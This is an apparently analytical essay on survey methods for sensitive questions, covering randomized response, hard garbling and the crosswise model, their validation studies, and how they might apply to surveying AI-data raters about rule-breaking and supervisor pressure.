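In Studies 2A and 2B, John and colleagues found that the problem disappeared when the behavior was socially desirable, and even when they merely framed it that way. This fits their explanation, since few people mind being thought to have done something admirable. In Study 3, they tested the explanation and found that respondents' concerns that their answers would be misinterpreted drove the low estimates.

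Framing seems less promising for raters. A vendor's questionnaire could describe AI use as a sign of initiative, but a rater who knows that AI use is grounds for dismissal has little reason to believe it. A flattering frame could also tempt people to claim the behavior falsely, which would raise the estimate without making it more accurate.

A design change may be more useful. In Studies 4 and 5, John and colleagues tried a simple modification meant to reduce respondents' fear that their answers would be misinterpreted, and it reduced the problem without removing it. It helped most when that fear was already high, as in Studies 5 and 6, and the fear is probably high among raters who could lose their jobs.

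A survey that uses a die could make a similar change by replacing the "yes" button with one labeled "This is true of me, or I rolled a one." An innocent rater who rolled a one could then click it without saying anything false. The new label would not change the odds, so a manager who understood the method would suspect her as much as before. The label would help if she disliked making a false confession, or feared that a manager might see "yes" beside her name and forget about the die.

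With hard garbling, innocent people don't have to confess, but a false complaint or admission can still be recorded under their names. John and colleagues tested devices that respondents operate themselves, so their experiments don't show how much people would mind such a record.

### Learning that "no" is safer

Respondents in Pittsburgh earned money by telling the truth. At the University of Lausanne, Chassang and Zehnder compared direct questioning, randomized response and hard garbling in the laboratory to test their prediction that randomized response with a die is no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation. *Data and Code for: Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) lists 36 sessions with 720 students, six sessions for each treatment. Sessions lasted about 90 minutes, and participants interacted anonymously and earned an average of 37 Swiss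 francs.

Hard garbling drew out more information than direct questioning, as the theory predicted, and randomized response did better than predicted. In the 2019 working paper, Chassang and Zehnder show that an existing model of bounded rationality can account for this. Such models assume that people do not always find the answer that serves them best.

Raters who follow the die without thinking about the consequences can protect those who do think about them. In the earlier example of supervisors who tell raters to approve unchecked answers, about 60 unpressured raters roll a one and are supposed to say "yes." If they all refuse, every complaint is real. If just 15 of them obeyed, and the pressured raters all followed the die, only 69% of complaints would be real. A pressured rater who has thought hard about retaliation could then complain with some cover.

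That cover lasts only as long as those colleagues keep obeying. Chassang and Zehnder ran their first sessions between March and May 2015, then a second set in October and November in which participants could learn from other people's experience. In the second set, behavior converged to the theoretical equilibrium, where randomized response loses its advantage over direct questioning but hard garbling keeps its advantage.

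A player may learn more from other people's results than from her own because she sees only the outcomes of the answers she chose. If she always says "yes" when the die tells her to, she never finds out how much safer she would have been with a "no," whereas results from many players include the outcomes of both answers.

However, experience doesn't always push people toward "no." Blume and colleagues told respondents after every round what the interviewer had concluded and how much they had earned. In the last 20 of the 40 rounds, respondents in the randomized sessions still told the truth most of the time. They had learned only from their own pairings, and the payments rewarded honesty. Learning seems to move people toward whatever the incentives support, which is the safe answer in a workplace with retaliation and no reward for obeying a die.

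Both versions of Chassang and Zehnder's paper, the 2019 working paper and the 2024 article, rest on experiments from 2015, but the later version makes milder claims. In the working paper, randomized response did "much better than expected," while in the article it "works better than expected." The theoretical prediction in the working paper is that randomized designs should fail to produce informative reports. In the article, it is only that they should do no better than asking directly, which allows that direct questions may get some honest answers.

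The more practical difference is that the published abstract omits the 2019 judgment that organizations cannot use randomized response systematically, and ends with the finding about learning. The published wording is closer to what the experiments tested. The 2019 judgment follows if workers take the survey repeatedly, learn how answers turn out for others and have no wish to follow the die for its own sake. An organization that has outsiders run the survey once may still get the better-than-expected results of the first sessions.

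Both versions also report that false accusations caused a small but persistent bias in the estimated difference between survey methods, which an organization would use to decide whether garbling is worth the trouble. Participants sometimes made false accusations, although in theory nobody does. Suppose direct questioning of 400 raters brings 20 real complaints, and hard garbling brings 40 real complaints and 4 false ones. A vendor that ignored the possibility of false complaints would conclude that garbling revealed 24 more victims, when it revealed only 20 more. That error would not change the choice of method, but it would matter a lot to the four falsely accused supervisors.

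### Small stakes

Respondents in these games risk much less than people do in a workplace. In Pittsburgh, each respondent's earnings depended on the average of three randomly chosen rounds, at ten units to the dollar. Being exposed with certainty in one round therefore reduced expected pay by about 50 cents, while telling the truth added about 12 cents at the higher reward and 6 cents at the lower. A respondent exposed in one round also started the next with a new shape and a new interviewer, whereas a rater could lose her job over a single answer.

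Because the researchers controlled the payments, the experiments are good evidence about causes. When Blume and colleagues halved the reward for truth and left the penalty alone, respondents with a square became less honest under both methods. When the researchers reversed the odds, people avoided the opposite answer. Differences between participants would not easily explain either change. The experiments also rule out the idea that refusals in real surveys come only from people who don't trust the researcher to keep the roll secret. In Pittsburgh, respondents still avoided the incriminating answer even though the interviewer could not see which question they had drawn.

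It is much less certain that the effects will be the same size among raters. The students had no reason to be ashamed of a square, since it wasn't something they had done, and they had no career at the university's laboratory to protect. Raters have more at stake, which could make them refuse more often. But a red-teamer who wants a hidden flaw fixed has a reason to speak up that the students with squares didn't have. It would be a mistake to predict a refusal rate for 400 raters from these games, but it seems safe to predict that some innocent raters will refuse and that this will make the estimate less accurate.

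### Raters who answer every month

A vendor that surveys its raters monthly would start with raters much like the novices in Chassang and Zehnder's first sessions. Most would never have used such a device, and some would use it as directed simply because the instructions said to. It is unclear how quickly they would come to resemble the players in the second set of sessions.

Raters would learn little from their own answers. A student in Pittsburgh got 40 rounds of feedback in one sitting, after practicing both roles. A rater would get only 12 rounds in a year, and she usually wouldn't find out who saw her answer or what they made of it. If she answered "yes" and nothing happened, she couldn't tell whether the die had protected her or nobody had looked at her answer.

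Raters would learn more from their colleagues. The GlobalLogic raters had internal social channels and a private union chat, where news of a dismissal after a questionnaire would spread. Like the second set of students, they could compare what happened to people who answered "yes" and people who answered "no." Their evidence would be weaker than the students', because managers rarely announce why someone lost their job. Raters might blame the survey for a dismissal that had another cause, and even a false rumor would be enough to make people answer "no."

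Raters who work alone through a crowd platform could remain novices for longer, because they have fewer chances to compare notes and high turnover would keep bringing in people who have never seen the survey. Raters could also learn the opposite lesson if a year of surveys passed without reprisals and the vendor fixed problems that the results revealed. The laboratory results do not rule that out, because the game was designed to include a fear of retaliation. But for a settled team whose members talk to each other and have seen colleagues punished, the experienced players' behavior is the better guide, and hard garbling is the safer choice for a survey that will run for years.

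Gradual learning would also distort the trend. Suppose the vendor uses the one-die design and 10% of its raters let an AI write their ratings every month. In January everyone follows the die's instructions. Each month after that, five more of the 60 or so rule-keepers who roll a one refuse to say "yes." Each refusal lowers the estimated number of rule-breakers by 1.5, so the estimate falls from 10% in January to under 1% in June. If the vendor had tightened its rules on AI use in February, it would probably conclude that the new rules had worked.

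## Surveys checked against known behavior

Blume and colleagues knew which students had a square because their computer had assigned the shapes. Researchers who survey people about tax evasion or shoplifting have no such record, so they need another way to tell whether a method works. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, distinguish three ways, and a method can pass one test and fail another.

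### Three ways to judge a method

A comparative study asks some randomly chosen respondents directly and others indirectly, and treats the higher estimate as more accurate. This "more is better" assumption makes sense if people often deny bad behavior and never falsely admit it. An aggregate-level study compares each method's estimate with a known total, such as an official vote count. An individual-level study uses records or observation to find out what each respondent did.

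A randomized answer doesn't show whether the person who gave it was honest, but an individual-level study can still measure errors in groups. Researchers apply the estimator separately to people known to have the trait and people known not to have it. If everyone tells the truth and follows the instructions, the estimates will be close to 100% for the first group and 0% for the second. An estimate of 70% in the first group means the method missed 30% of the people with the trait, and an estimate of 8% in the second is a false-positive rate of 8%.

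Suppose a vendor tries two indirect methods on its 400 raters, 40 of whom have let an AI write their ratings. Method A persuades ten more rule-breakers to admit it than direct questioning does. Method B persuades nobody, but its instructions confuse some raters who kept the rule. Ignoring chance noise, the results might look like this:

| Method | Rule-breakers counted, of 40 | Rule-keepers wrongly counted, of 360 | Estimate |
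|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| Method A | 30 | 0 | 7.5% |
| Method B | 20 | 20 | 10% |

B would look best in a comparative study, because its figure is the highest, and in an aggregate-level study, because its 10% matches the true rate. Only an individual-level study would show that B made nobody more honest and that half the people it counted as rule-breakers had kept the rule.

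A vendor that wants only the total might not mind, but B's estimate would become misleading as soon as behavior changed. If every rater stopped using AI, B's estimate would still be between 5% and 6%, while A's would be zero.

### The case for randomized response

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2005) pooled 6 individual-level and 32 comparative studies from the first 35 years of randomized response. In the individual-level studies, every respondent was known to have the sensitive trait, so each method's error rate is the share of respondents it missed.

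| Method | Times tested | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 7 | 38% | 10 points |
| Face-to-face interview | 5 | 42% | 10 points |
| Telephone interview | 1 | 46% | 14 points |
| Written questionnaire | 1 | 47% | 14 points |
| Questions on a computer | 1 | 62% | 19 points |

Randomized response did best, but it still missed more than a third of the people with the trait. Its lead over face-to-face interviews was small compared with the standard errors, and three of the other methods had only one test each. The studies were also small, averaging 157 respondents.

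In individual studies, randomized response missed anywhere from 11% to more than half of respondents. Face-to-face interviews did better in two of the five studies that compared the methods, missing 40% compared with 43% for randomized response in one, and 16% compared with 28% in the other.

The largest gain came from a Dutch study by van der Heijden and colleagues, in which every respondent had committed benefit fraud. Two randomized designs missed 51% and 54% of them, compared with 75% for face-to-face interviews and 81% for a computer questionnaire. But if everyone in Warner's design answered by coin toss, the estimated fraud rate would be 50%, which is also closer to the true rate than either direct method came. Nothing suggests that the Dutch respondents all did this, but when everyone in a sample is guilty, honest admissions can't be distinguished from random ones.

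There are more comparative studies, and they also favor randomized response. It gave the supposedly truer figure for 168 of 226 items, on subjects from abortion to cheating in exams. The average differences are equivalent to randomized response giving an estimate of about 8% where a written questionnaire gives 5%, and about 10% where a face-to-face interview gives 5%. The advantage was larger for more sensitive topics, as rated by four university staff members.

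Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues were somewhat reassured that the two sets of studies agreed. But everyone in the individual-level studies had the trait, so those studies couldn't have revealed false positives and don't support the assumption that higher estimates are more accurate.

Large differences between studies also remained after the researchers accounted for topic, study quality and randomizing device. They concluded that surveyors could not yet adequately control the method. The differences may have arisen because some respondents understood the method better than others, but the original reports seldom described how well respondents understood it.

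### A vote count in Mississippi

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A telephone poll the day before found 44% of likely voters opposed, but 57.6% voted "no." Apparently, many people were unwilling to tell a pollster that they opposed it.

Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, used the official count to test several methods. They telephoned 2,655 people listed in the state's records as having voted, in 19 counties where opposition had been unexpectedly strong. In those counties, 65.3% had voted "no." Among people who told the interviewer directly how they had voted, only 40% said "no."

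For randomized response, the interviewer asked people to toss a coin in private and say "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted "yes." Someone who had voted "no" could say "no" only after tossing tails, so the researchers doubled the share of "no" answers. About 32% of those who answered said "no," which gives an estimated "no" vote of 63%. Across the 19 counties, the randomized estimates were off by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers adjusted for nonresponse. Direct questioning was off by 23 to 25 points, and the list experiment by about 14 to 18.

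This is the best aggregate-level evidence for randomized response, but it doesn't show that deniability made people honest. The coin could force only a "yes," the respectable answer. A "no" proved that a person who followed the instructions had not voted for the amendment, so the incriminating answer was unprotected. People may have felt safer because of the coin without realizing this. But the design never made the amendment's supporters give the embarrassing answer, which avoids the refusals by innocent people that John and colleagues found.

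Confused respondents could also have improved the estimate. Half of the people who answer at random say "no," and the method doubles the share of "no" answers, so it counts all of these people as "no" voters. There is some evidence of such confusion from a practice question that asked whether people had voted. Everyone should have said "yes" whatever the coin showed, but about 8% said "no," which is what would happen if a sixth of respondents answered at random. If those same people also answered the amendment question at random, the estimate for everyone else would be only about 56% "no" votes.

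Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that mistaken "no" answers explain their survey's success, because counties with more of these mistakes on the practice question did not have higher estimates on the main one. But when they asked how the practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, a sign that some people may have skipped the toss. Allowing for this lowered the estimate for the main question to 54.9%, which is still much closer to the official result than 40%.

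Only 5.3% of the sample took part, so respondents may have voted differently from the counties as a whole, which makes the official count an imperfect standard. Such a difference doesn't explain the gap between the methods, however, because the researchers assigned the questions at random.

### Crowd workers who cheated at dice

Höglinger and Jann tested three indirect methods on people much more like AI raters. In November and December 2013, they recruited 6,505 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for a survey about mood and personality. Most had taken part in such research before, with a median of 50 earlier studies. The survey paid $1, and a dice game offered another $2. They analyzed 6,152 responses after excluding, among others, people who failed an attention check or had no recorded roll.

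Half of the workers played a prediction game. They privately guessed how an on-screen die would land, rolled it and reported whether they had guessed correctly. Nobody could tell which players cheated, but the total can be estimated. Out of every 100 players, about 42 claimed to have guessed correctly. Only about 17 should have done so by chance, so about 25 cheated.

The other half won $2 if they rolled a six. The software recorded each roll, so the researchers knew who had lied. They did not tell the workers about the recording, but it was obvious that the researchers could check. Only about 5% cheated.

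After the game, the researchers asked the workers whether they had reported the result honestly. They randomly assigned each person to direct questioning, forced response, the unrelated question or the crosswise model. They promised all the workers that their answers would not affect their pay.

The researchers could not identify individual cheaters in the prediction game, but anyone who reported a wrong guess had given up the $2 and was almost certainly honest. The share of these people who admitted to cheating was therefore the false-positive rate. The researchers assumed that real winners made false admissions at the same rate, subtracted these from the total admissions among people who claimed to have won, and attributed the rest to cheaters.

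| Method | Cheaters missed, prediction game | Honest players counted as cheaters, prediction game | Honest players counted as cheaters, roll-a-six game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 90% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Forced response | About 90% | Below 0% | Below 0% |
| Unrelated question | 85% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Crosswise model | 72% | 10.7% | 11.9% |

The negative rates for forced response mean that some honest players refused to say they had cheated when the device's result required it. The unrelated-question method avoided this problem but got hardly any more cheaters to confess than direct questioning did, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

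In the roll-a-six game, direct questioning missed 29% of cheaters. The indirect methods missed more, up to 59%, although the differences may be due to chance. Only about 19 people in the direct group had cheated, so the 29% is a rough figure. Höglinger and Jann suggest that some cheaters admitted it when asked directly because a lie could be checked, and that the indirect methods gave such people a safe way to lie.

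None of the indirect methods classified more players correctly than direct questioning in either game. The crosswise model did worst, significantly so in the roll-a-six game. Yet it would have looked best in a comparative study, because it gave the highest estimate for four of the five sensitive behaviors in the survey. It would also have looked best in an aggregate-level study of the prediction game, where about 25% of players had cheated. The crosswise estimate was a little over 15%, while the other methods gave less than 5%, but more than half of the players in that 15% were honest.

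Random answering may also explain some of the crosswise model's apparent success with cheaters. If about 21% of players answered at random, that would account for the false positives in the prediction game and raise admissions among cheaters from 10% to about 19% without making anyone more truthful. The observed rate was 28%, so some of the improvement may be real.

With the same error rates, a crosswise survey of the 400 raters would count about 11 of the 40 rule-breakers and 39 of the 360 rule-keepers as breaking the rule. Its estimate would be 12.4%, apparently much closer to the true 10% than the 1% from direct questioning. But if every rater then stopped using AI, the estimate would fall only to 10.7%, and because the method adds noise, the vendor would have almost no chance of noticing the change.

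The study has limits as a guide to how raters would behave. Some players may have cheated unknowingly, for example by rolling again after a loss because they missed the rule that only the first roll counted. That would affect all the methods, so it shouldn't change their ranking much. The bigger limitation is that lying about a $2 game is a minor offense with no lasting consequences. Still, the players were paid online workers working through unfamiliar instructions on their own, as many raters would be.

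### The crosswise model's record

Two meta-analyses from 2021 found that the crosswise model usually produces higher estimates than direct questioning. Schnell and Thomas (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, compared 141 items from 33 publications and found that crosswise estimates were 4.9 percentage points higher on average. Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality of the Crosswise Model for Assessing Sensitive or Transgressive Behavior*, reviewed 45 studies and pooled 89 items. At the average difference they found, a direct estimate of 5% would correspond to a crosswise estimate of about 12%. They called the model "valuable and promising."

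Random answering pulls crosswise estimates toward 50%, so it could produce both results. If the true rate and the direct estimate are both 5%, the difference that Schnell and Thomas found would appear if 11% of respondents answered at random. The larger difference would appear if about a sixth did.

Sagoe and colleagues also report that the model's advantage grows with the question's sensitivity, but they measured sensitivity by how far the direct estimate was from 50%. Random answering has the greatest effect when the true rate is far from 50% and none when it is exactly 50%, so we would expect this pattern even if the model made nobody more honest. Of the 45 studies, 39 relied on "more is better," only eight assessed the effects of failing to follow the instructions, and only Höglinger and Jann's validated answers at the individual level.

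Schnell and Thomas were more cautious, and doubted that the model improves estimates for the general public. They found smaller differences in general populations than in highly educated groups such as students. This counts against the view that confusion explains the whole difference, since we would expect more confusion, and so larger differences, outside universities.

A simple test is to ask about something that almost nobody has experienced. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The estimated rates were both practically zero with direct questioning, but 8% and 5% with the crosswise model.

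Sagoe and colleagues' meta-analysis includes an item from this survey with a direct estimate of zero. That appears to be the organ question, since nobody who was asked it directly said "yes." If so, the meta-analysis counted the false 8% in the crosswise model's favor.

Höglinger and Diekmann also compared answers about a school-leaving qualification with information the panel members had given earlier. The crosswise model had a false-positive rate of 7%, but false negatives canceled out the false positives. Its overall estimate was therefore close to the true total, and a study that compared only totals would have missed the problem.

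In *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann (2021) repeated the test with 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss online panel. They added a question about dengue fever, which is also very rare in both countries. The crosswise estimates for the three conditions ranged from 5.2% to 14.7% and averaged 10.7%, almost the same as the false-positive rates on Mechanical Turk. The list experiment did better, as only one of its six estimates was clearly above zero.

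Careless reading was one cause of false positives in the Swiss panel, where 58% of crosswise respondents spent less than 30 seconds on the instructions. Their false-positive rate was about 13 points higher than that of people who took longer. Asking people whether they had answered at random helped little, because fewer than 5% said they had and correcting for them barely changed the estimates.

The harmless questions also caused false positives. The researchers expected 19.7% of fathers to have been born between the 1st and 6th of a month, but 29.6% of the Swiss respondents who were asked directly said theirs was. An error of that size would produce a crosswise estimate of 16% for a disease that nobody had. Some people may not know their father's birthday, and others may have clicked without reading. Using the observed percentages instead of the expected ones made the false positives statistically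 indistinguishable from zero among the students but not in the Swiss panel.

Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020), in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?*, tested whether misunderstanding caused the false positives. According to Sagoe and colleagues' summary, detailed instructions reduced them among highly educated people. Such instructions might therefore work better for a team of specialist red-teamers than for a large and varied crowd of raters.

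Walzenbach and Hinz (2023), in *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions*, separated honesty from random answering without individual records. They asked about good behavior that is rare, such as giving blood, and bad behavior that is common, such as jaywalking. People tend to overreport giving blood, so greater honesty should lower the estimate, while random answering should raise it toward 50%. For jaywalking, greater honesty should raise the estimate and random answering should lower it.

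They ran five experiments, including these two, among residents of the German city of Konstanz, and could not verify in any of them that the crosswise model had reduced dishonest answers. People who had seen the format in earlier years did not answer it any better, so a vendor can't count on practice to solve the problem.

### Why the verdicts differ

The findings conflict partly because the studies used different standards. Many favorable results come from studies that treated higher estimates as evidence of success or sampled only people who had the trait. Neither kind of study can detect false positives. The surveys also differed in ways that could change how people answered.

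Many of the older studies used interviewers. In the comparative studies in the 2005 meta-analysis, randomized response had a larger advantage over face-to-face interviews than over written questionnaires, which makes sense if people are most embarrassed in front of another person. An interviewer can also explain the device and notice confusion. In Mississippi, interviewers led each person through a practice question, whereas the workers on Mechanical Turk had only the screen. But direct questions on a computer still had an 81% error rate in the Dutch fraud study, so using a screen doesn't guarantee honest direct answers.

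The device matters too. The forced-response survey on Mechanical Turk told some honest players to say they had cheated, while the Mississippi version never asked an innocent person for an embarrassing answer. The crosswise model also avoids this, but it requires people to combine two answers in their heads and to know a relative's birthday or house number.

Respondents can understand the instructions without trusting the method. In a survey of 1,644 Iranian university students that Sagoe and colleagues describe, 40% said they fully understood the crosswise model and 34% said they fully trusted it. In interviews with 20 academics in Germany, Switzerland and the UK, most could follow the instructions, but many did not see why they worked. Those who understood the model were no more honest than the others. Explaining the method better might therefore reduce random answers without persuading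 anyone to confess.

The stakes may matter most for raters. The 2005 meta-analysis found that randomized response had a larger advantage over direct questioning on more sensitive topics, so a trivial dice game may understate that advantage. But outside researchers had promised the workers that admitting to cheating would not affect their pay, and in the prediction game 90% of the cheaters who were asked directly still denied it. A rater who could be dismissed for an honest answer has even more reason to deny cheating.

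## A workplace trial among garment workers

The crowd workers who cheated at dice had only $2 at stake. A study in Bangladesh offers better evidence about employees who fear for their jobs. Boudreau and colleagues had interviewers phone garment workers and ask whether their supervisors had abused them. The study was the first test outside a laboratory of hard garbling, in which the survey system changes a known share of "no" answers to "yes."

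The employer, whose name the researchers keep confidential, makes clothing and has more than 25,000 workers in about half a dozen factories. Its senior managers wanted better relations with workers and hoped eventually to collect feedback continuously. They gave the researchers access to two plants, where 93% of the managers were men and 81% of the workers surveyed were women.

The researchers had reason to expect workers to underreport harassment. In an earlier survey of garment workers, conducted in their communities, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment at work, but only 1% said they had experienced it.

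### What the interviewers asked and promised

An institute at BRAC University in Bangladesh ran the survey. Its interviewers, all women, called outside working hours and asked each worker to choose a time when she could talk in private. They tried to recruit 3,578 workers and surveyed 2,245, a response rate of 63%. Most of the others never answered the phone, probably because the company's list of numbers was out of date. Ninety-six percent of the workers the interviewers reached agreed to take part, so fear of the survey explains little of the nonresponse.

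For each sensitive question, the interviewer read out a list of actions and asked whether the worker's line supervisor had done any of them against her will in the past year. One list covered threats, another covered physical harassment such as slapping, and a third covered sexual harassment, from remarks to touching. The worker answered "yes" if anything on the list applied, without saying which.

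For hard garbling, the researchers sorted the workers by team and sex. In every ten consecutive workers, they selected two whose answers the system would record as complaints whatever they said. Interviewers explained that a "yes" would always stay a "yes," that the system would sometimes change a "no," and that at least one in five recorded answers would be a "yes." A worker who complained would therefore never be the only one with a recorded complaint. The interviewer still heard the true answer and, following the script, promised that no one "aside from me" would ever know it.

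The researchers chose a rate of 20% partly because one in five is easy to explain and because workers in focus groups and pilots felt it gave them real protection.

They also tried two ways of making workers less afraid of a leak. Some interviewers built rapport by chatting briefly or at length about family and hobbies, and some interviews left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Combining these features gave nine groups. The last three columns show by how many percentage points each group's complaint rate differed from the first group's.

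| Questions | Asked about team | Rapport | Workers | Threats | Physical | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | None | 412 | (9.9%) | (1.5%) | (1.8%) |
| Direct | Yes | Short | 190 | −3.1 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Direct | Yes | Long | 188 | −1.5 | +0.9 | +4.1 |
| Direct | No | None | 197 | −1.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Direct | No | Short | 189 | −3.4 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Garbled | Yes | None | 416 | −0.3 | +4.9 | +4.5 |
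| Garbled | Yes | Short | 188 | +1.8 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| Garbled | Yes | Long | 195 | +6.1 | +2.4 | +7.8 |
| Garbled | No | Short | 270 | +6.5 | +7.9 | +8.7 |

The differences for the garbled groups have standard errors of 2.5 to 5.2 points, so the rows are too noisy to rank.

Interviewers entered each answer as a secret number code, so hard garbling in this version depended on them entering the right codes. One interviewer did not follow the procedure, and the researchers discarded all 101 of her interviews. They also dropped one worker who was under 18, which left 2,143 for the analysis.

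### How much complaints rose

Pooling the groups gives more precise estimates of each feature's effect. This table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Complaint | Hard garbling | Rapport | No team questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | +4.5 (1.5 to 7.4) | +1.1 (−2.8 to 5.1) | +1.0 (−3.8 to 5.8) |
| Physical harassment | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.8) | −0.9 (−4.9 to 3.0) | +2.8 (−0.8 to 6.4) |
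| Sexual harassment | +4.8 (2.5 to 7.0) | +1.9 (−1.7 to 5.5) | +0.5 (−3.5 to 4.4) |

Boudreau and colleagues report that, relative to the first group, garbling increased complaints of threats by 45%, physical harassment by 290% and sexual harassment by 271%. The last two increases are so large because hardly anyone in that group complained of either kind of harassment. The reported rates correspond to about six complaints of physical harassment and seven of sexual harassment, so a few more would have made the percentage increases much smaller. Among everyone who received direct questions, 1.9% complained of physical harassment and 2.8% of sexual harassment, compared with 5.7% and 7.7% of everyone who received garbled ones. By this comparison, garbling roughly tripled complaints, rather than nearly quadrupling them as in the headline figures.

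Neither building rapport nor leaving out the team questions had a statistically significant effect. The confidence intervals are wide, though, and for several outcomes they include effects as large as that of garbling.

Brief rapport-building and leaving out the team questions may also have helped garbling work. Workers who received garbled questions with no other change reported no more threats than the first group did. The largest increases came when the researchers combined garbling with both features. The combination raised reports of threats by significantly more than the sum of the separate effects, but the data were too imprecise to tell whether the same was true for the two kinds of harassment. The result for threats would fit hard garbling's dependence on trust in whoever runs the survey.

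Under the plainest direct questioning, 19.1% of men and 8.0% of women reported threats, and 4.4% of men and 0.9% of women reported physical harassment. For sexual harassment the figures were 1.5% and 1.9%, but the men's figure seems to come from one man out of 68. Garbling raised reports of threats by 12.2 points among men and 2.7 among women, a difference that is only just statistically significant. It raised reports of sexual harassment by 9.2 points among men and 3.7 among women, and of physical harassment by 6.0 and 4.1, but each of these differences between men and women could be due to chance. The survey can't show whether men suffered more abuse or were only more willing to report it.

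Rapport seemed to raise women's reports of sexual harassment and lower men's, although neither change was significant. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that small talk with an unknown woman may have made men suspicious.

### Whether the extra complaints were true

Nobody knows which workers were abused by their supervisors, so the trial relies on the assumption that more reports of abuse mean more honest answers. That assumption failed for the crosswise model, where people who answered at random made the method look successful.

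Random answering could also produce this pattern of results. If 10% of the workers who received garbled questions had answered by coin toss, complaints would have risen by about 4.0 points for threats and 4.8 for each kind of harassment. The actual increases were 4.5 points for threats and 4.4 and 4.8 for the two kinds of harassment. We might have expected a real gain in honesty to vary more between the question about threats, which 10% of workers answered "yes" to, and the questions about harassment, which fewer than 2% did.

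Boudreau and colleagues checked for confusion. Before the sensitive questions, interviewers asked workers in the garbled groups whether two statements about the method were true, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. When the researchers counted those workers as answering "no," garbling still raised complaints by at least about 3.5 percentage points on every question. Someone who guesses gets both statements right a quarter of the time, so perhaps another 3% passed by guessing, which would account for less than 1.5 points of the remaining increase. However, both statements were true, so a worker who agreed with everything the interviewer said would also have passed.

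As a second check, interviewers asked everyone directly, right after the garbled questions, whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled groups said "yes" about as often as the others. This counts against the reassuring script having made them trust the researchers more in general, and against their having answered carelessly throughout. It doesn't rule out that they were confused only during the garbled questions.

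Workers might also have lied on purpose. Boudreau and colleagues assume that nobody did, because complaints were rare and harassment carries a stigma. They tested this by comparing workers with different levels of schooling. They reasoned that workers hoping to become supervisors had the most to gain from a false accusation, and factories usually promote people with at least eight years of schooling. They found no consistent difference between workers above and below that level. Among women, though, the entire increase in reports of sexual harassment came from those with more schooling, as the researchers would expect if ambitious workers were lying. It could equally be that better-educated women understood the protection better, and among men the larger increase came from those with less schooling.

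Most of the extra complaints are probably real, because few workers failed the checks and interviewers explained the method aloud, but the trial doesn't show how many were false. Many victims may also have still kept quiet, and Boudreau and colleagues regard their estimates as a likely lower bound.

The researchers left out a randomized-response group because respondents elsewhere had so often ignored the randomizing device, so the trial doesn't show how well the method would have worked in these factories. The results also come from a single employer, which had invited the survey. Workers were questioned in only one round, so the claim that hard garbling keeps working over time still rests on laboratory evidence.

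### Setting the number of altered answers in advance

Selecting two workers in every ten is an example of blocked garbling, which fixes the number of preselected answers in advance. For the 400 raters, this method cut the standard error from 2.4 percentage points to about 0.75.

In that example, 40 raters intend to report their supervisor. If the system changes each of the other raters' answers independently with a probability of 0.2, it changes 72 answers on average, with a standard deviation of 7.6. Each change above or below that average shifts the estimate by 1.25 raters, so the standard error is 9.5 raters.

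If the system picks exactly 80 of the 400 in advance, the only number the vendor lacks is how many of those 80 would have complained anyway. That number averages eight, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so the standard error is only three raters.

In general, if i is the share of respondents who intend to report, g the garbling rate and n the number of respondents, the standard errors due to garbling are

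separate choices: √[(1 − i)g / ((1 − g)n)]

blocked: about √[i(1 − i)g / ((1 − g)n)].

Blocking therefore multiplies the error by the square root of i, the share who intend to report. It removes about two-thirds of the error if 10% intend to report, and nine-tenths if 1% do. In the Bangladesh trial, with about 1,000 workers in the garbled groups and 7.7% reporting sexual harassment, separate choices would have added an error of about 1.5 points to that estimate. Full blocking reduces this to about 0.4 points. Both figures are in addition to ordinary sampling error.

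If the records leak, blocking by team protects raters least in the teams with the most recorded complaints, where retaliation may be most likely. If each rater is preselected independently, a recorded complaint has the same 36% chance of being real in every team. If two raters are preselected in each team of ten, the chance is only 10% in a team with two recorded complaints, because the preselected answers account for both. It rises to 40% with three complaints, 55% with four and 64% with five.

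### Estimates for teams

Boudreau and colleagues accepted weaker protection because they wanted to know how many teams had a problem, and blocking by team makes that number much easier to estimate.

Suppose the 400 raters work in 40 teams of ten, with two preselected in each. A team in which nobody complains has two recorded complaints. A team with one complainant has three, unless the complainant is one of the two preselected raters, which happens 20% of the time. If 24 teams have two recorded complaints and 16 have three, the vendor divides 16 by 0.8 and estimates that 20 teams have a complainant. If some teams had four, the vendor would first estimate how many teams had two complainants, then subtract their expected contribution from the lower counts.

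The calculation works down from the highest count and requires that no team has every answer recorded as a complaint. This held in Bangladesh, where no team had more than five recorded complaints. Real teams did not divide evenly into tens, so the researchers tracked how many preselected workers were in each team.

When each worker's answer is randomized separately, the calculation starts from the teams with no recorded complaints. A team of ten without a complainant has no recorded complaints only 11% of the time, so each such team observed represents about nine teams without a complainant. Among 40 teams, observing one more or one fewer would change the estimated share without a complainant by 23 percentage points. In the blocked example, one more team with three recorded complaints changes the estimate by only 3 points.

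Boudreau and colleagues estimated that 72% of the 112 teams in the trial had at least one worker who reported threats, 40% had at least one who reported sexual harassment, and 25% had at least one who reported physical harassment. The standard errors were between 4 and 7 percentage points. Among teams with one report, only 8% had a second for sexual harassment, 14% for physical harassment, and 17% for threats. The researchers concluded that the company could not solve the problem by firing a few supervisors, and that a rule requiring two victims to come forward would miss most cases.

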